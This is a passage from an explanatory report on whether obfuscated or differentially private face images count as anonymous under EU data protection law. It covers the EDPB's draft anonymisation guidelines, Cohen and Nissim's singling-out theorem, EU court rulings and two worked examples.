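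Neither route controls what a finished model can do with new photographs. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose image encoders such as CLIP can recognise people, although nobody trained them to do so. At a strict threshold, simple classifiers could extract little identity information from the encoders' outputs, with CLIP leaking the most. To remove this information, George and colleagues averaged an encoder's outputs for each person, found the directions in which these averages differ, and deleted those directions from every output. In one example, they removed 192 of CLIP's 512 directions. This brought simple linear classifiers close to chance accuracy, but the argument behind the method covers only linear attacks.

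| | Obfuscate, then train | Train on clear images with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | Whoever obfuscates the images | Everyone who stores the clear images or trains on them |
| What is protected | The obfuscated part of each image | The contribution of one image to the model, or of one person if the training groups images by person |
| What may be published | The obfuscated images and any model trained only on them | The model and the pictures it generates, but not the training images |
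| Typical ε | 0 for a black box; 0.1 to 1 for DP-Pix, but only for a change in m pixels | 1 to 10 for one image, with a δ below one over the number of images |
| Cost | Under 1 point on ImageNet and up to 2.5 in pose estimation; much more if the task needs the face | About 8 points on CIFAR-10 for DP-SAPF at ε = 10; more for small or finely divided datasets |

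## Whether a stated k or ε makes an image anonymous in law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, does not apply to anonymous data, so it does not restrict a company from sharing or training on photographs it has really anonymised. Data are anonymous if they don't relate to a person, or if nobody can identify that person by means "reasonably likely to be used". The regulation does not specify a value of k or ε that meets this test.

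### What counts as identifying someone

The fullest recent account of this test is the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators. A picture of a person relates to that person by its content, so the only question for a photograph is whether the person can be identified.

Identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that somebody could treat them differently. An attacker can do this without knowing the person's name. In the EDPB's example, many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, so that description identifies that person.

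An image can be anonymous in law if the chance of identifying someone from it is insignificant in practice, even if it isn't zero. A method of attack doesn't count if it is impossible, takes disproportionate time, cost and labour, or breaks a law that people actually obey. A contractual promise not to identify people is weaker protection than a legal ban, and the EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try.

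The test also covers any additional information an attacker could obtain, and technology that is available now or reasonably foreseeable. For faces, that means auxiliary images and recognition models. Tekli and colleagues distinguish attackers who know only the obfuscation method, and can try to restore a face, from those who also know who might be in the pictures, and can train a recogniser on those people. A company that publishes blurred pictures of its staff next to a page of staff portraits gives everyone the second kind of knowledge.

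An obfuscated image can stop being anonymous in law, even if nobody alters it, when a better recogniser makes identification likely enough. The data then become personal again, and the EDPB holds whoever is processing them accountable. It recommends periodic reassessment, and expects AI agents to make scattered information easier to find and combine. Better recognisers can make a measured re-identification rate out of date, but they cannot exceed the limit set by an ε that covers any two images.

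A dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. If it fails for some people and the holder doesn't handle their data separately, the GDPR applies to the whole set. One recognisable face that the detector missed could therefore bring every image in the set under the GDPR.

### Singling out, linking and inference

In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, named three risks that anonymisation has to deal with: *singling out* (isolating one person's record), *linking* (connecting records about the same person or group) and *inference* (deducing something about a person with significant probability). It concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out but not the other two. For differential privacy, it said only that each of the three risks "may not" remain.

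The assessment of k-anonymity applies fairly well to k-Same, because giving everyone in a group the same face hides who is who within the group. An attacker can still combine two releases or infer traits that the whole group shares.

The new guidelines will replace the 2014 opinion once they are final, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Public consultation was open until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft turns the three risks into criteria called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meet all three are safely anonymous. If data fail one, the holder has to analyse them further to determine whether they are still anonymous.

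In one EDPB example relevant to the 1/k limit, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees but gets only one right with any confidence, and can't tell whose. The EDPB doesn't count this as a successful attack. A recogniser that labels all three copies of a k-Same face "Ben" gives much the same result, but the comparison soon stops holding when k = 2 and the attacker has some outside knowledge about the two people.

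For inference, the draft proposes a comparison that closely resembles differential privacy. It compares data produced from the full original dataset with data produced after everything about John Smith has been removed. If an observer can infer the same thing about him from both versions, the inference comes from knowledge of the population and not from his data. The inference about Dwork and Roth's smoker passes this test for the same reason. A privacy loss ε for one person's whole contribution limits how much the two versions can differ, but the EDPB gives no ε below which the difference stops mattering.

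### Cohen and Nissim's theorem

Cohen and Nissim's *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019) challenged the 2014 verdict on singling out before Cohen developed the downcoding attack. In the paper, the attacker sees a mechanism's output and writes a description, called a *predicate*. The attack succeeds if the description fits exactly one record in the original data.

Some descriptions succeed by luck. Among 365 people, "born on 30 April" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time, and anyone could have written it without seeing any data. The definition therefore looks at the *weight* w of a description, the share of the whole population that it fits. With n records drawn independently from that population, a description chosen blindly isolates one of them with probability

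n · w · (1 − w)^(n−1),

which is about nw when w is tiny. A mechanism prevents *predicate singling out* if seeing its output doesn't help an attacker do noticeably better than this with very rare descriptions.

ε-differential privacy limits an attacker's chance of isolating someone in the data. Suppose one person's record is replaced with a stranger's before the mechanism runs. The output then doesn't depend on that person, so if the attacker uses it to choose a description that fits a fraction w of the population, the description fits that person with probability w. Restoring the real record multiplies this probability by at most e^ε. Adding these bounds for all n people gives the attacker a chance of at most e^ε · nw of isolating someone. With 1,000 people and a description that fits one person in a billion, an attacker who hasn't seen the output has about a one-in-a-million chance, and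 at ε = 1 seeing it raises that to at most about 2.7 in a million.

k-anonymity has no such limit. Suppose a table has dozens of columns, and the published description of one group is so detailed that hardly anyone outside the group fits it. All k members do. If the holder has replaced birth dates with years, the attacker can add an unrelated condition about the hidden part, such as "born on an odd day". With k = 2, this picks out exactly one of the two about half the time. For larger groups, the attacker needs a condition that fits one person in k, and the success rate is (1 − 1/k)^(k−1), which is 41% at k = 5 and never falls below 37%.

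The two verdicts differ partly because the Working Party looked for a unique row in the published table, while Cohen and Nissim look for a unique person in the original data. The EDPB's new criterion can still generally be tested on the published data alone, so k-anonymity would probably pass again.

Cohen and Nissim argue that isolating "a woman with these traits, born on an odd day" can be a stepping stone to greater harm, even if the attacker doesn't know her name or whether the attack worked. They didn't intend to imply that preventing predicate singling out guarantees privacy. Kulynych and colleagues explain that preventing it is necessary for privacy but not sufficient, so a mechanism that does so may still leak in other ways.

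The theorem has two requirements that image methods often fail to meet. First, ε must cover everything the data contain about a person, because the proof replaces all of it. If ε = 0.5 covers a change of only 16 pixels, replacing a whole AT&T face can raise ε to 322, and the resulting bound, e^322 · nw, is too large to limit anything. If ε covers only the face region, the attacker can still describe the person's coat and dog. Second, the records must be independent draws, which ten frames of one video are not.

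### One picture, several legal answers

The EU Court of Justice ruled in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. The comments were personal data for Deloitte only if it could reasonably identify the writers. The agency still had to inform the writers about who would receive their comments, because the data were personal for the agency when it collected them.

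A holder who keeps the clear photographs can usually match them to the obfuscated copies, so the copies remain personal data for that holder even if a recipient can't identify anyone. On the EDPB's reading of the ruling, if the recipient is reasonably likely to pass the copies to someone who may be able to identify the people in them, the copies are personal data for both the recipient and that person. Publication is the extreme case of passing them on, and in an earlier case about a press release, the Court took into account what investigative journalists could find out.

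The EDPB applied a similar test to trained models in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, it must leave only an insignificant chance that the training data of the people concerned can be extracted from it or obtained through queries. Neither the label "trained with differential privacy" nor an ε for single images is enough to show that a model meets this test for somebody who appears in twenty training images.

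The Commission tried to narrow the definition of personal data in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Governments commented on the proposed recital in a document from the Council of the EU (2026). The recital would have made data personal only for a later recipient who could identify the person, not for the organisation that passed the data on. A company that could not recognise the people in its blurred pictures could then have treated the pictures as anonymous, even while sending them to a company that could identify those people.

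The EDPB and many governments objected. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that in October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the existing definition. Its text would instead clarify pseudonymisation and when a person counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The existing definition still applies, and negotiations can't begin until Parliament has its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, a December report by the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, describes Parliament's talks as paused over a split in its largest group.

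### The unit behind ε

Near and colleagues' US guide to evaluating differential privacy claims, NIST SP 800-226, treats the *unit of privacy*, meaning whatever differs between two neighbouring inputs, as part of the guarantee. The guide has no legal force in Europe, but the unit of privacy is the issue that causes the most trouble for images. An ε that covers one event in a person's data is a weaker guarantee than the same ε covering all their data, so ε can't be judged without knowing the unit. Experts have also not agreed on a single value of ε that is safe for every use.

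The EDPB's closest equivalent to a unit is the *record*, which covers all the data known to relate to the same individual. The EDPB notes that in a set of face photographs, a record may consist of one, several or all of the pictures of a person. Because of the word "known", a holder who has never sorted the pictures by person might argue that pictures of the same person are separate records. Relying on that argument seems risky, since a face recogniser can do the sorting. A guarantee that covers all of a person's images together does not depend on it.

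### Two photographs

Suppose a company publishes portraits of its 40 employees, obfuscated using DP-Pix with 16 × 16 blocks, m = 16 and ε = 0.5. Each picture is unique, so the set fails No Record Isolation. Anyone can collect clear portraits from the staff page, obfuscate them in the same way and train a network on them. Fan's network identified the right person 43.75% of the time in a set of this size, a rate that is hard to call insignificant. The portraits would almost certainly be personal data, even though the stated ε is correct for differences of up to 16 pixels.

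At ε = 0.1 the same attack did little better than guessing. The company might have a reasonable case that the images are anonymous, but it would be based on the test rather than the theorem. The EDPB cautions that it is typically difficult to tell whether inaccuracies are large enough to prevent linking, because noisy data can leak information in unexpected ways. The company would have to repeat the test as recognisers improved, or if it published more pictures of the same people.

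The second photograph shows a baker in the doorway of a shop, with a black box over the whole face and the shop's sign visible. The box gives ε = 0 for the face, but the neighbours know who opens the shop each morning, and a stranger can read the sign and search the web for the owner. The picture is therefore personal data for almost anyone who receives it, including a laboratory that wants it only to train a model to detect doors. The laboratory may still be able to use it lawfully, but it needs a legal basis, as it would for a clear photograph of the baker.
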